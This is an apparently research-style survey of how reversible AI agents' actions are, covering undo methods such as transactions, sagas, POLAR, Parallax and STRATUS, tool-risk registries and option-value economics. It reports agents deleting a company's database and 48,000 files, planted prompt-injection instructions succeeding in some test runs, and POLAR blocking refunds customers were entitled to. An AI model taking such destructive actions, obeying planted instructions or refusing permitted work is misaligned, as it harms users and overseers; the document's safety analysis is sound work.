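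In an earlier interview on the same podcast, AXRP (2021), Krakovna said that a useful measure probably could not be free of human values. She was unsure whether adding preferences to a penalty is easier than teaching a machine human values directly, but thought people might find a separate penalty easier to interpret.

Legal scholars and philosophers had run into the same difficulty with environmental rules. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observed that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time flows in one direction. He distinguished the value of keeping options open for an uncertain future from the loss of something unique. The bathwater is unique, while a factory can mix more industrial water. Manson (2007) separated thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" and examined whether each is purely descriptive or partly a value judgment. Mixing two kinds of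 salt water is thermodynamically irreversible whatever the water was for, but so is stirring milk into tea, so a robot can't use that sense to decide which buckets to avoid.

### The same command in different circumstances

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an AI agent's actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that someone can compensate for, and those that are irreversible. It defines a task's "reversibility ratio" as the share of its tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse, and treats this ratio as known before the agent starts work.

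Deleting a file is reversible if a backup exists, but Zhai and colleagues give deleting unique data without a backup as an example of an irreversible action. Suppose an agent has four tools, which read files, create files, delete files and send emails. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. The share of tools whose actions are reversible is then 3/4 if someone has backed up the files and 2/4 if nobody has, so the list of tools alone does not determine it.

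Whether a backup makes a deletion reversible depends on the backup's age and condition. A copy from last week restores only last week's file, and an encrypted copy is useless if someone has lost the key. A reversible deletion can also become irreversible later, for example if the backup disk fails an hour afterwards. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for restoring the earlier state exactly: there must be a complete record of that state, whoever took the action must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. Even closing a browser tab may or may not lose a half-written draft, depending on how the page stores text and how the user reopens it.

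Whether an action can be reversed also depends on what happens after it. Suppose an agent wrongly changes a paragraph at nine o'clock, and a colleague adds two pages to the same file at ten. Restoring the copy from before nine brings back the earlier state exactly but deletes the colleague's work. People usually want the file as it would have been without the agent's change, and no backup contains that version. Designers of side-effect penalties similarly had to choose whether to compare outcomes with the starting state or with what would have happened anyway.

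A sensible response is to include the circumstances in the description of the action. "Delete a file" can't be labelled reversible or irreversible, but "delete a file after confirming that a complete copy exists elsewhere" can be labelled reversible with much more confidence. Planning researchers do something similar when they ask whether an action is reversible throughout a chosen set of states. Including the circumstances works when the agent can check them before it acts. If it can't check for a copy, it has to assume that there is none.

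### Who reverses it, at what cost and by when

Railway could restore PocketOS's database from its disaster backups but Jer Crane could not, so over that weekend the deletion was reversible for Railway but not for PocketOS. Similarly, a bank may be able to recall a transfer that its customer cannot, and an administrator can reopen an account that an agent has closed.

Waghmare and Sufi judge each action by what the person or program taking it can reverse, and they put actions that need another person's help to reverse in a more serious class. This is a good rule for deciding when an agent may act alone, because an agent can't count on reaching a cloud provider's chief executive on a Sunday. It would be too strict for estimating how much PocketOS stood to lose, because help did eventually come.

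The cost of reversal can also change after the action. In the online shopping example from Canonaco and colleagues, undoing an order can cost as little as 3 before the item ships, because the agent can cancel the order instead of returning the item, but costs at least 12 afterward. An agent with a budget of 5 can reverse the order only before the item ships. The agent does not know how soon that will happen when it places the order, so under their definition the order is not reversible within any budget below 12.

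Whoever calls an action reversible may not be the one who has to do the work of reversing it. An airline that wrongly cancels 300 bookings might call the mistake reversible because it will reinstate anyone who spends two hours on the phone. Restoring all 300 bookings this way would take passengers 600 hours but barely affect the airline's budget.

A reversal can also come too late to be useful, as it did for the rental firms that needed their records on Saturday morning. In environmental science, the deadline may be thousands of years away. For *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) screened 996 scientific articles in full and found 91 that made substantive use of these terms. About three-quarters of those gave no definition.

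Two influential studies in their sample, both on climate tipping points, distinguish a political time horizon of less than a century from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. If a glacier needed 3,000 years to grow back, its loss would be irreversible on the political horizon but reversible on the 10,000-year ethical one.

Buhr and colleagues also found scientists using "irreversible" categorically, for changes such as extinction that nobody can reverse on any timescale. This is a good objection to the idea that reversibility is always relative, because some losses are permanent for everyone, however much time and money they have.

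The relative account can include these losses as extreme cases. Canonaco and colleagues prove that an action reversible within one budget is also reversible within any larger one. The same should be true of a later deadline or a party with more authority, since extra time and powers don't prevent anyone from doing what they could do without them. An action that nobody could reverse even with unlimited time, money and authority is therefore irreversible under any tighter limits. Such an action can be called irreversible without specifying a budget, deadline or party, but it is still necessary to specify which differences count.

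### Steps and sequences

Suppose a company keeps a contract in two places. An agent can safely delete either copy, because anyone can restore it from the other. If it deletes both, the contract is gone. An agent that looked up "delete one copy" in a table of reversible actions would find both deletions acceptable.

Computer scientists who study reversible programs have a good reply to this. *Compositional Reversible Computation* (2024) traces the idea to Lecerf, who defined a reversible computing machine as one in which every state has at most one next state and at most one previous state. On this view, a program is reversible if it uses only invertible parts and combines them in ways that keep the whole invertible. Reversing its steps from last to first then undoes the program. By this standard, deleting the second copy was never reversible, because no other copy was left by then, so it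 was a mistake to give every deletion in the table the same label.

This reply is correct for exact inverses that take no time or money and never expire, but ordinary ways of undoing things rarely meet all these conditions. Refunding one mistaken payment might take an employee five minutes, but refunding 10,000 would take more than 800 hours. If a shop accepts cancellations for 24 hours and an agent places wrong orders for three days before anyone notices, only the last day's orders can still be canceled.

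Small differences can also add up. Suppose the robot replaces 1 percent of the bucket's water with pool water, stirs it, and does this 100 times. People at the factory might not notice any single replacement, but by the end about 63 percent of the original industrial water is gone. Unless every step restores the previous state exactly, the final state can be far from the original.

Conversely, a step that nobody can reverse may be harmless. A used one-time login code won't work again, but the service will send another. An agent can often recreate a scratch file it has deleted. Some irreversible steps are precautions, such as permanently canceling a stolen bank card. A rule that judged each type of step separately could forbid all of these and still let the agent delete both copies of the contract.

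Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes regulating whole sequences of actions to prevent human extinction and irreversible global catastrophes. Designers can leave obviously dangerous actions out of the set available to an agent, but Osogami argues that a capable planner may still choose a dangerous sequence of thousands or millions of actions, even if each one is acceptable in normal conditions. He also considers it impractical to judge each action by the state of the world, because nobody can fully observe that state or list everything that might cause a catastrophe. The agent's actions are easier to monitor because its designers know which ones are possible and the agent can record them.

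Osogami therefore proposes a limit on how many actions in a row an agent may take on its own. If enough evidence shows that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, the agent may take T. For example, good experience with sequences of 99 actions would justify a limit of 100. An agent that reached the limit before finishing would have to shut down or continue under a person's careful supervision. The count could include only actions with outside effects, such as commands to other software, not the individual words a model generates. If several agents worked together, the limit would apply to all their connected actions. A developer would submit the list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the safety evidence to a regulator.

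This addresses harm that builds up over many steps, but the evidence would be hard to collect. An agent with 20 possible actions has about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten, so testers can try only a tiny fraction, and a planner may choose a sequence they missed. The supervisor would also need to know what the agent did before the limit. If the agent deletes one copy of the contract, gets approval to continue and then deletes the other, a supervisor who looks only at the second step will see nothing wrong.

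Osogami presents the proposal as a starting point. He acknowledges that length is not a direct measure of risk, and that ignoring the starting situation is a practical compromise. He has no solution for agents that contribute to the same result by chance. A short sequence can also be disastrous, as with the deletion at PocketOS, which took only one command. A limit on length could therefore supplement a check on each action but not replace it.

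### What someone has learned

Suppose an agent emails a list of everyone's salaries to the whole company. An administrator can delete the message from every inbox, but people who have read it still know what their colleagues earn. A backup doesn't help, because the company hasn't lost the list. To reverse the disclosure, the company would have to make people forget what they read and find every copy they had made.

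Waghmare and Sufi therefore class deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message afterward. They are less sure about actions that disclose information as a side effect, such as moving a meeting in a shared calendar, which may notify everyone invited. They classify such a change by whether someone can restore the calendar, but say the boundary needs clearer guidance.

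*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo in terms of consequences as well as commands. Restoring a file on one's own computer does not retract a version already made public, and canceling a command does not remove data that someone has copied. People who have read a message still know what it said after it is deleted, even if the mail program treats deleting as the inverse of sending.

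An agent can forget things more easily than a person can. Zhai and colleagues point out that an agent's context, the text it is working from, can always be cut back to an earlier point. This can remove all trace of a salary list the agent has just read, unless the list has been saved elsewhere in its memory. Cutting back the context does not take back an email the agent has already sent.

Still, the effects of a disclosure may not last as long as the knowledge itself. Information often matters because of what someone can do with it, and the owner may be able to change that. If an agent reveals a password, a new password makes the old one useless, though an intruder may have used it in the meantime. A premature product announcement matters much less after the official launch. But a patient can't change a leaked medical diagnosis. An irreversible disclosure also isn't always serious, for example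 if the company was already planning to publish its salaries the following week.

### One email and six questions

Whether an action is reversible depends on the situation, which differences count, who would reverse it, and the deadline and budget for doing so. An action is reversible in a given situation if that party can remove all the differences that count before the deadline and within the budget. Those differences may include what people have learned. The same definition covers a sequence of actions, because earlier steps are part of the situation and all the steps draw on the same time and money.

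Suppose a furniture company's sales agent emails a quote to a hotel. It offers a price of €40,000 instead of €48,000 and accidentally attaches another customer's confidential price list. Each of the six can make the mistake easier or harder to reverse:

| | Easier to reverse | Harder to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Sending the quote to one hotel | Sending it to 5,000 subscribers |
| Situation | The mail system is still holding the message | The hotel's manager has read it |
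| Differences that count | The price the hotel will pay | What the hotel knows about the other customer |
| Party | An employee who can cancel outgoing mail | The agent, which can only send mail |
| Deadline | Before the hotel signs next week | Before its owners meet in ten minutes |
| Budget | A day of staff time | One more email |

If the mail system holds outgoing messages for 30 seconds, an employee who notices the mistake in that time can cancel the email before it reaches the hotel. The email is still irreversible for the agent, which doesn't have permission to cancel it.

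Once the manager has read the message, whether the email can be reversed depends mainly on which differences count. If only the final price matters, a correction before the hotel signs undoes the mistake. If the hotel's trust matters too, the correction is compensation, which is how Zhai and colleagues class it. If the other customer's secrecy matters, the email is irreversible. The hotel and the other customer would probably label the email differently, so the company has to decide whose concerns count before it chooses a label.

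A designer who wants a single label for each tool can fix the other five items in advance, using strict assumptions. For example, "reversible" might mean that the agent can restore everything its users care about, without help, within an hour and for less than €10, in any situation where it is allowed to use the tool. An action that passes this test also passes if more time or money is available, or if a more powerful party does the reversing. Sending an ordinary email fails. If the email were held for 30 seconds and the agent had permission to cancel it, the agent could reverse the action, but only if it noticed the mistake in that time.

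## Undo and recovery in AI agents

Database engineers developed two methods for undoing work long before anyone built an AI agent. Transactions let a program cancel unfinished work as if it had never started, and sagas pair each finished step with another step that compensates for it. Researchers have recently adapted both methods for agents, but they have rarely measured how often recovery works.

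### Transactions and their limits

Suppose a bank's program moves €100 between two accounts by subtracting it from the first and then adding it to the second. If the computer crashes between the two steps, €100 disappears. To prevent this, the program groups both steps into a transaction. The database keeps enough information to restore the old balances until the program "commits" the transaction, which makes both changes permanent. If anything goes wrong before then, the database rolls back to the old balances. Other programs normally can't see the half-finished transfer, so they don't act on it.

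Rollback restores the earlier state exactly, but it works only before the commit. Waghmare and Sufi found this limit when testing a tool that lets agents change data in SQLite, a small and widely used database. The tool committed each change before it returned its result to the agent, so when they sent a rollback command, there was no open transaction to cancel. An agent that notices its mistake on reading the result therefore cannot undo it with a rollback.

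An agent could in principle keep one transaction open until it had finished its whole job, but the job may take hours, and databases often stop other programs from changing the records that an open transaction uses. Many jobs also involve several organizations, and an airline and a hotel won't hold transactions open in their booking systems until a customer's agent decides.

### A trip that fails halfway

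In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas for jobs that take too long for a single transaction. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes the method and adapts it for AI agents. A saga divides the job into smaller transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, that commit separately. Each Tᵢ has a compensating transaction, Cᵢ, to undo its effects. If T₃ fails, none of its changes take effect, and the program runs C₂ and then C₁.

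For example, an agent might arrange a trip to a conference as follows:

1. It buys a flight for €300, which it can cancel for a fee of €60.
2. It reserves a hotel room, which it can cancel for free until six o'clock.
3. It tries to buy a conference ticket and finds that the conference has sold out.

The saga cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveler loses €60 but avoids paying for a pointless trip. The cancellations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the hotel had offered a discount to the airline's passengers, canceling the flight first might have changed the terms of the hotel booking.

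Compensation, such as canceling a hotel reservation, is weaker than rollback because it can leave some effects in place. If an agent reserved the last room, another guest may have booked elsewhere before the agent canceled. A compensating step can also fail. If the hotel's website is down until the free cancellation deadline has passed, the agent can no longer cancel for free. The program therefore needs a lasting record of what it still has to cancel and a way to alert a person when it can't.

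The order of the steps also affects the cost. If the agent had tried to buy the conference ticket first, it would have discovered the problem before spending anything. It usually makes sense to start with the steps that are likely to fail and end with those that are expensive to reverse. These rules conflict when a step is both likely to fail and expensive to reverse, such as buying a nonrefundable ticket that may sell out.

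A saga can help only if the program can identify which steps belong together. In an example from Chang and Geng, AI agents book a flight and a hotel independently. When the flight is later canceled, the system may not detect the inconsistency, leaving the hotel reservation active.

### Changing the instructions partway

An agent may also need to undo correct work because its user has changed their mind. Zhai and colleagues studied this problem using their four classes of action: "idempotent" (their term for actions that change nothing), reversible, compensable and irreversible.

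The name "idempotent" is a little misleading. An action is normally called idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and the formula that Zhai and colleagues give matches this definition. Deleting a file is idempotent in this sense, even though it changes the world.

Suppose an agent has emailed guests a proposal for an indoor dinner, and the user then asks for an outdoor barbecue. Zhai and colleagues define the cost of adapting as the cost of compensation plus the work the agent has to throw away. Their main proposition gives the cost of dealing with an earlier action that conflicts with the new instructions:

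- If the action changed nothing, there is no cost.
- If it is reversible, the agent pays for the inverse action.
- If it is compensable, the agent can't avoid paying for compensation.
- If it is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions.

One paper concludes that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility." The proof takes about a sentence per class, because each result follows from the definition of the class. The proposition is still a useful reminder that a more capable model can't unsend an email. But a more capable model might have checked details such as the venue with the user before sending it, so greater capability can reduce the harm before an action, even if it can't afterward.

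Zhai and colleagues also expect at least (1 − ρ) × n of an agent's n actions to carry unavoidable costs, where ρ is the reversibility ratio, the share of the agent's tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse. This minimum doesn't follow from the ratio, which depends on the tools an agent has, not how often it uses them. An agent with two tools for reading and two for sending messages has a ratio of 0.5, so the formula predicts that at least five of its next ten actions will carry such costs, but it could take all ten without sending anything.

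Their program for handling changes, the Revision Absorber, looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. It goes back to the point just before that action, reverses or compensates for everything since where it can, and continues from there. Zhai and colleagues compared it with six other methods in 1,008 runs of the language model DeepSeek-V3, 144 for each method. The agent had to plan an event, arrange a trip or publish a report, which took 12 to 15 steps. Another copy of DeepSeek scored the results from 1 to 5:

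| Method | Quality | Earlier actions discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Know about the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Compensate for everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Return to a saved checkpoint | 2.96 | 3.35 |
| Return to the first compensable action | 2.90 | 0.74 |
| Continue with the new instructions, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

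The Absorber's results were about as good as those of a full restart, which discarded 14.6 times as many actions. But the timing of the changes made a large difference in discarded actions almost certain. Each change arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action, so the Absorber had at most one action to reverse. Zhai and colleagues also tried other timings, using a scripted substitute for the language model. When the change came after all the hard-to-reverse actions, the Absorber discarded 2.10 actions and a restart discarded 7.67, about 3.7 times as many. In the main experiment, the Absorber also used about 17 percent more tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) than restarting did.

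There is only weak evidence that undoing earlier actions improves the result. On average, the Absorber scored 0.29 points higher than an agent that followed the new instructions without undoing anything. But when Zhai and colleagues broke the scores down by reversibility ratio, the agent that undid nothing scored at least as high as the Absorber at three of the four ratios. The breakdown is hard to reconcile with that agent's overall average of 2.78, because its scores at the four ratios ranged from 2.78 to 3.70. On a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the Absorber scored 2.07, and an agent that ignored the new instructions scored 2.08.

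All the tools were simulated and came with their classes already labeled. The Absorber did not have to determine whether a real hotel would refund a booking, and Zhai and colleagues leave tests on live services to future work. Real tools are harder to label, partly because the right label depends on the circumstances.

### Labels for 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi tried to label real tools in *Can You Undo It?*. They took 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software, and drafted a registry of labels with AI assistance. They use five classes, each with a suggested rule for the agent:

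| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify someone | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
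| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

The main addition to Zhai and colleagues' four classes is R3, which also covers changes to passwords, access rights and service availability. Of the 203 tools that change something, 57 percent are in the irreversible class and only 15 percent are restorable. The share of agents' actions that are irreversible may differ, because an agent may use one tool hundreds of times and another never. The labels are also cautious, since a tool gets the class of its most serious effect unless a rule covers a safer way of using it.

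Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and left two unrated for lack of evidence. Of the other 148, Sufi agreed with the registry on 75, chose a more serious class for 67 and a less serious one for six. Agreement was high for the two extreme classes, at 28 of 34 tools with no effect and 30 of 34 irreversible ones, but only one of 31 ratings matched for restorable tools.

The sample included every restorable and compensable tool, which lowered the overall agreement. Weighting each class by its share of the registry raises agreement from 51 to about 74 percent. But the disagreement about restorable tools matters because agents can use tools with that label to change something before anyone has approved it. An AI system also proposed 139 of the 148 ratings, and Sufi approved them in batches, so the review was not an independent check.

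Developers of many MCP tools also supply hints, such as whether a tool only reads data or might destroy something. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes for 481 tools. For 118 of them, or 24.5 percent, the result differed from the registry. The hints gave a more cautious class for 85 tools and a less cautious one for 33. Some differences were inevitable because the hints cannot express compensation. More worryingly, ten tools that the registry lists as irreversible had read-only hints.

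The registry may be wrong in some of these cases. Even so, a company's choice between the hints and the registry would determine whether an agent needs approval to use 61 of the tools.

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their classes to recordings of 2,158 runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when their program would have requested approval. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have made 1,904 requests, or about 1.6 per run. A simpler rule requiring approval before every change would have produced 1,895 requests, so the more detailed classes did not reduce the number.

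They did help against attacks. In the other 949 runs, testers had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. The attack achieved its goal in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of these to a particular action. Their program would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. It would have caught the additional 11 because it treats a request for a web page as a possible leak once the agent has read some data, since the request can carry that data to an outsider. The improvement therefore came from tracking disclosure, not from better labels for ordinary undo.

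Saving a copy of a file before changing it can make the change reversible, which should reduce the need for approval. In the ordinary runs, this would have removed only one of the 1,904 approval requests. Of the 59 additions to files in the recordings, 15 met the conditions for a private copy, and 14 of those were in the attack runs.

### When undo erases someone else's work

To test what undo does to a colleague's later work, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a text file, sometimes followed by an edit from a second writer. They then tried three ways to undo the first edit, on four versions of the file:

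| What the second writer did | Restore the old copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Merge the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | restores the file | restores the file | restores the file |
| Edited another paragraph | erases the second writer's work | changes nothing | removes only the agent's edit |
| Edited the same line | erases the second writer's work | changes nothing | changes nothing |

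All four versions gave the same results. The merge compares the file before the agent's edit, the file just after it and the current file. Differences between the first two are the agent's changes, and differences between the last two are someone else's. When both have changed the same line, the merge can't separate their changes, so a person has to decide.

Undo can remove the wrong change. Programmers use Git to record successive versions of their code, called commits, and often undo the latest commit by going back one. In Waghmare and Sufi's test, a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, so going back one removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file remained on the disk. In another test, the same undo command erased Git's record that a merge was in progress. The registry had listed committing as restorable, so that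 label needs an extra condition.

In the SQLite tests, the agent's tool created a table, and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its state before the agent acted, but it also erased the new row. A check that compared only the first and last states would have reported a perfect recovery.

A more careful method worked better for changes to existing rows. The test program recorded the old value and restored it only if the agent's value was still there. This undid the agent's change when the second writer had edited a different row, and kept the newer value when both had edited the same row.

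Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge several limits of these tests. They chose situations that would challenge particular labels, so the results don't show how often undo fails in ordinary use. The tests had writers take turns and did not cover simultaneous edits or crashes. The test program supplied the copies, merges and safety checks, which a company adopting the labels would have to build for itself. The recordings could not show what the agent would have done after a refusal, or whether people would have approved the right actions. Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that their labels reduce harm in practice.

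### Four sources of an undo step

AI agents get their undo steps in different ways. POLAR uses a list written by people, SagaLLM has a language model write the step, Parallax saves a copy, and STRATUS keeps a record of its actions.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for an undo step before the agent acts. For each tool that can change something, a person writes down which other tool reverses it and how completely, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for a sequence of actions is the lowest step score in its undo plan. For example, a plan with steps scored 0.99 and 0.81 gets 0.81, which is just above POLAR's threshold of 0.80. If the sequence also included an irreversible payment, the score would be 0 and POLAR would block the sequence. POLAR doesn't run the undo plan or test whether it would work.

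Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. They attempted 150 runs with each method for each of the 18 combinations of model and company. Average task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in only eight of the 18. At the airline, POLAR raised the scores of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 but lowered those of the two stronger ones. At the retailer, it often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may have been entitled to, and one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

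Even the airline gains may have had little to do with undo. Kang and colleagues tested a version of POLAR that recognized only perfect inverses. The airline's list contained none, so this version refused nearly every change, yet it raised one small model's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for full POLAR in the same tests. Weak models may make so many bad changes that refusing almost everything helps. The scores measure completed tasks, and nobody checked which blocked actions would have caused harm.

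In an ordinary saga, programmers write the compensating steps in advance for each kind of job. In SagaLLM, Chang and Geng instead have language models work out what to record and how to reverse each step, while a separate agent checks the results. When a step fails, SagaLLM traces which other steps depend on it and compensates for those. Having models write the compensating steps could save a lot of programming. But a model that misunderstands a hotel's refund policy when it makes a booking may make the same mistake when it writes the cancellation, and a checker built on a similar model may miss it too.

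Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM improved consistency, validation and coordination in planning tests. Kang and colleagues tested a simplified method based on SagaLLM's compensation steps, and it raised scores in seven of their 18 combinations. They did not reproduce the full system, so their result is limited evidence about SagaLLM itself.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design that separates the model proposing an action from the program carrying it out. Before that program overwrites or deletes a file, it automatically saves a complete copy where the model can't alter it. A user can restore the copy with a single command. By default, the system keeps up to 100 copies for up to 30 days. If each deletion produced its own copy, that limit would be far too low for an accident like the one in which Claude Code deleted 48,000 files.

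Fokou acknowledges that saved copies can't reverse an email or a request to another company's service, and recommends human approval for such actions. The published tests measure how well Parallax blocks attacks, not how well it recovers from them. With its default settings, it blocked 277 of 280 simulated attacks. Of the three that got through, a saved copy could have reversed only the file deletion, not the web request or the command that displays a computer's settings.

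Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) designed STRATUS, a group of AI agents that repairs faults in cloud computing services, so that a failed repair should not leave the service worse off. The system records its actions and measures how severe the fault is before and after each attempt. If the fault has become worse, an undo agent reverses the recorded actions, starting with the most recent. For example, if two parts of a service are failing and a change of settings leaves five failing, STRATUS restores the old settings and tries something else.

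This makes it safer to experiment, but only when the measurement can detect the harm. For example, a repair that deleted old backups might not make the fault look any worse. Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents on two sets of tests, but this doesn't show how often the undo agent succeeded. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud computing, found that the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

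| System | Source of the undo step | When it is used | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR | a list written by people | never; POLAR blocks actions without a good undo plan | higher task scores in 8 of 18 combinations |
| SagaLLM | a language model | after a step fails | better consistency in planning tests |
| Parallax | a copy saved before the change | when a user asks for it | 277 of 280 attacks blocked |
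| STRATUS | a record of its own actions | when a repair makes the fault worse | at least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier agents |

The results are not comparable because each team measured something different. A company could combine the methods, for example by using saved copies for its own files and compensating steps for bookings made elsewhere.

### Restoring an agent's memory

Many agents now keep notes, preferences and unfinished tasks from one session to the next. If an agent has stored a wrong refund policy, restoring the bookings it mishandled won't correct the policy, and the agent may mishandle later bookings in the same way. Its operators also have to correct the stored policy and find the other decisions that relied on it.

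Restoring an agent's memory without restoring the outside world can lead the agent to repeat actions it has already taken. Suppose an agent pays an invoice at noon, and its operators then restore it from a copy saved at eleven. The agent no longer remembers the payment and may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence that keeps a separate record of irreversible effects, so that a restored agent doesn't simply repeat them.

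*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents with lasting memory. Only 27, or about 6 percent, offered any way to roll back decisions that depended on stored information, while 269 dealt with retrieving information and 200 with storing it.

These figures are estimates, and the collection is not a representative sample. Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for work on rollback and related subjects, which probably raised the share of works that offer it. But the collection also includes many works that had little reason to offer rollback, such as tests of how well a model can search a long document. Sampling less easily explains the lack of results, since none of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had been corrupted, or what resources it required.

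## What reversibility and slowness cost, and when they pay

Slowing an agent down delays its useful actions along with its mistakes, and someone has to build, store and test every means of undoing an action. In the 1970s, economists studying the loss of wild land worked out when it is worth giving something up to keep an option open. Their argument applies to AI agents too, although later work found exceptions.

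### The argument from uncertainty

Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming now or decide later. It knows roughly what the crops would earn, but not what the forest's species might turn out to be worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that the government should be less willing to clear the forest now than a comparison of average values would suggest.

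Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the assumptions behind this result:

1. The future benefits are uncertain.
2. One choice is permanent, and the other leaves both choices open.
3. Better information will arrive before the next decision.
4. That information will arrive whether or not anyone takes the permanent step.
5. The best choice is always all or nothing, because benefits rise in proportion to the area cleared.

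Someone who decides after learning the facts can choose the best option in each case, while someone who decides beforehand has to use the same option in all of them. The average result from choosing the best option in each case can't be lower than the best average from a single option. The chance to learn therefore either adds value to waiting or adds nothing.

Fisher and Hanemann's example is a perennial wild relative of corn from the mountains of Mexico. In their partly hypothetical figures, the future benefits of developing its habitat average $3.1 billion, compared with $0.76 billion for preserving it. Even so, the option to decide later is worth $328 million, so waiting is better unless the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that.

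The third assumption is easy to overlook. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* stresses that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. It also describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which waiting for information had some value, but this mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world.

### A worked example

An agent proposes new prices for a shop. They have a 50% chance of raising the shop's profit by €20,000 and a 50% chance of lowering it by €10,000. The shop prints its prices in an annual catalog, so it can't change them later. Adopting the new prices at once is worth €5,000 on average.

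The shop could instead have an analyst study the prices for a week. It would lose 2 in sales but learn whether the prices are good, and adopt them only if they are. Or it could publish the prices online and go back to the old ones if sales disappoint, in which case its net loss would be 4.

| Choice | Good prices | Bad prices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once, with no undo | 20 | −10 | 5 |
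| Wait, learn, then decide | 18 | −2 | 8 |
| Act at once, and undo if necessary | 20 | −4 | 8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then act | 18 | −12 | 3 |

Here, either delay or undo alone raises the value from 5 to 8. Having both adds nothing more, because a shop that has already rejected the bad prices has nothing to undo.

Economists measure the gain from waiting in two ways. Fisher and Hanemann compare waiting with and without information, which gives an option value of 8 − 3, or 5. The OECD compares waiting with the best immediate decision, which gives 8 − 5, or 3. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* says investors should commit only when deferring costs more than the information is worth. The shop should also wait under this rule, because deferring costs it 2 and the information is worth 5.

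The fourth assumption matters when choosing between delay and undo. If the shop can find out whether the prices are good only by trying them on real customers, the analyst learns nothing during the week and waiting is worth 3. Publishing the prices with an undo is still worth 8, because the shop learns from how customers respond.

The tie between delay and undo also depends on the odds:

| Chance that the prices are bad | Act at once, no undo | Wait and learn | Act, and undo if necessary |
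|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 16 | 17.6 |
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 80% | −4 | 2 | 0.8 |

The shop has to wait through the delay every time, but it has to reverse prices only when they are bad. Being able to undo changes is therefore usually the less burdensome precaution for an agent that is mostly right, provided that this ability is easy to maintain. Delay is better for proposals that are likely to be wrong.

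### When expecting to learn favors less caution

The 1974 result covers all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to print the new prices. It is less certain to hold when the choice is how much to do.

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) considers a product that people enjoy now but that may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on how much they consume in total, and scientists will learn more about the toxicity later. Whether people should consume less until then depends on their attitude to risk.

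For one standard family of preferences, a single number describes this attitude. At 1, doubling someone's wealth halves the value of an extra euro to them, and at 2 it cuts that value to a quarter. Gollier and colleagues proved that the prospect of better information reduces present consumption only if the number is below 1, and increases it if the number is above 1. People who expect to manage the risk well later have less reason to worry about the future, which can outweigh their reasons for caution. Published estimates of the number range from 0.1 to 100.

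In their simulations, better information cut present consumption from 10 units to 4 when the number was 0.5. Consumption fell below 2 when people also could not remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed naturally, so irreversibility made them more cautious. With the number at 2, irreversibility still favored caution, but the overall effect of better information could be to increase or reduce present consumption.

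Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the older view. They argue that conditions like those of Gollier and colleagues are sufficient but not necessary for learning to favor flexibility. They accept some exceptions, which they consider unusual. For example, a person who strongly prefers steady spending may save less when expecting to learn what future savings will earn, even though saving keeps more options open.

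A company that is still finding out how reliable an agent is has to decide how many customer accounts the agent may handle. If the company expects to have a good monitor next month, it might reasonably allow fewer accounts now, or more, and it can't decide between these on economic grounds alone.

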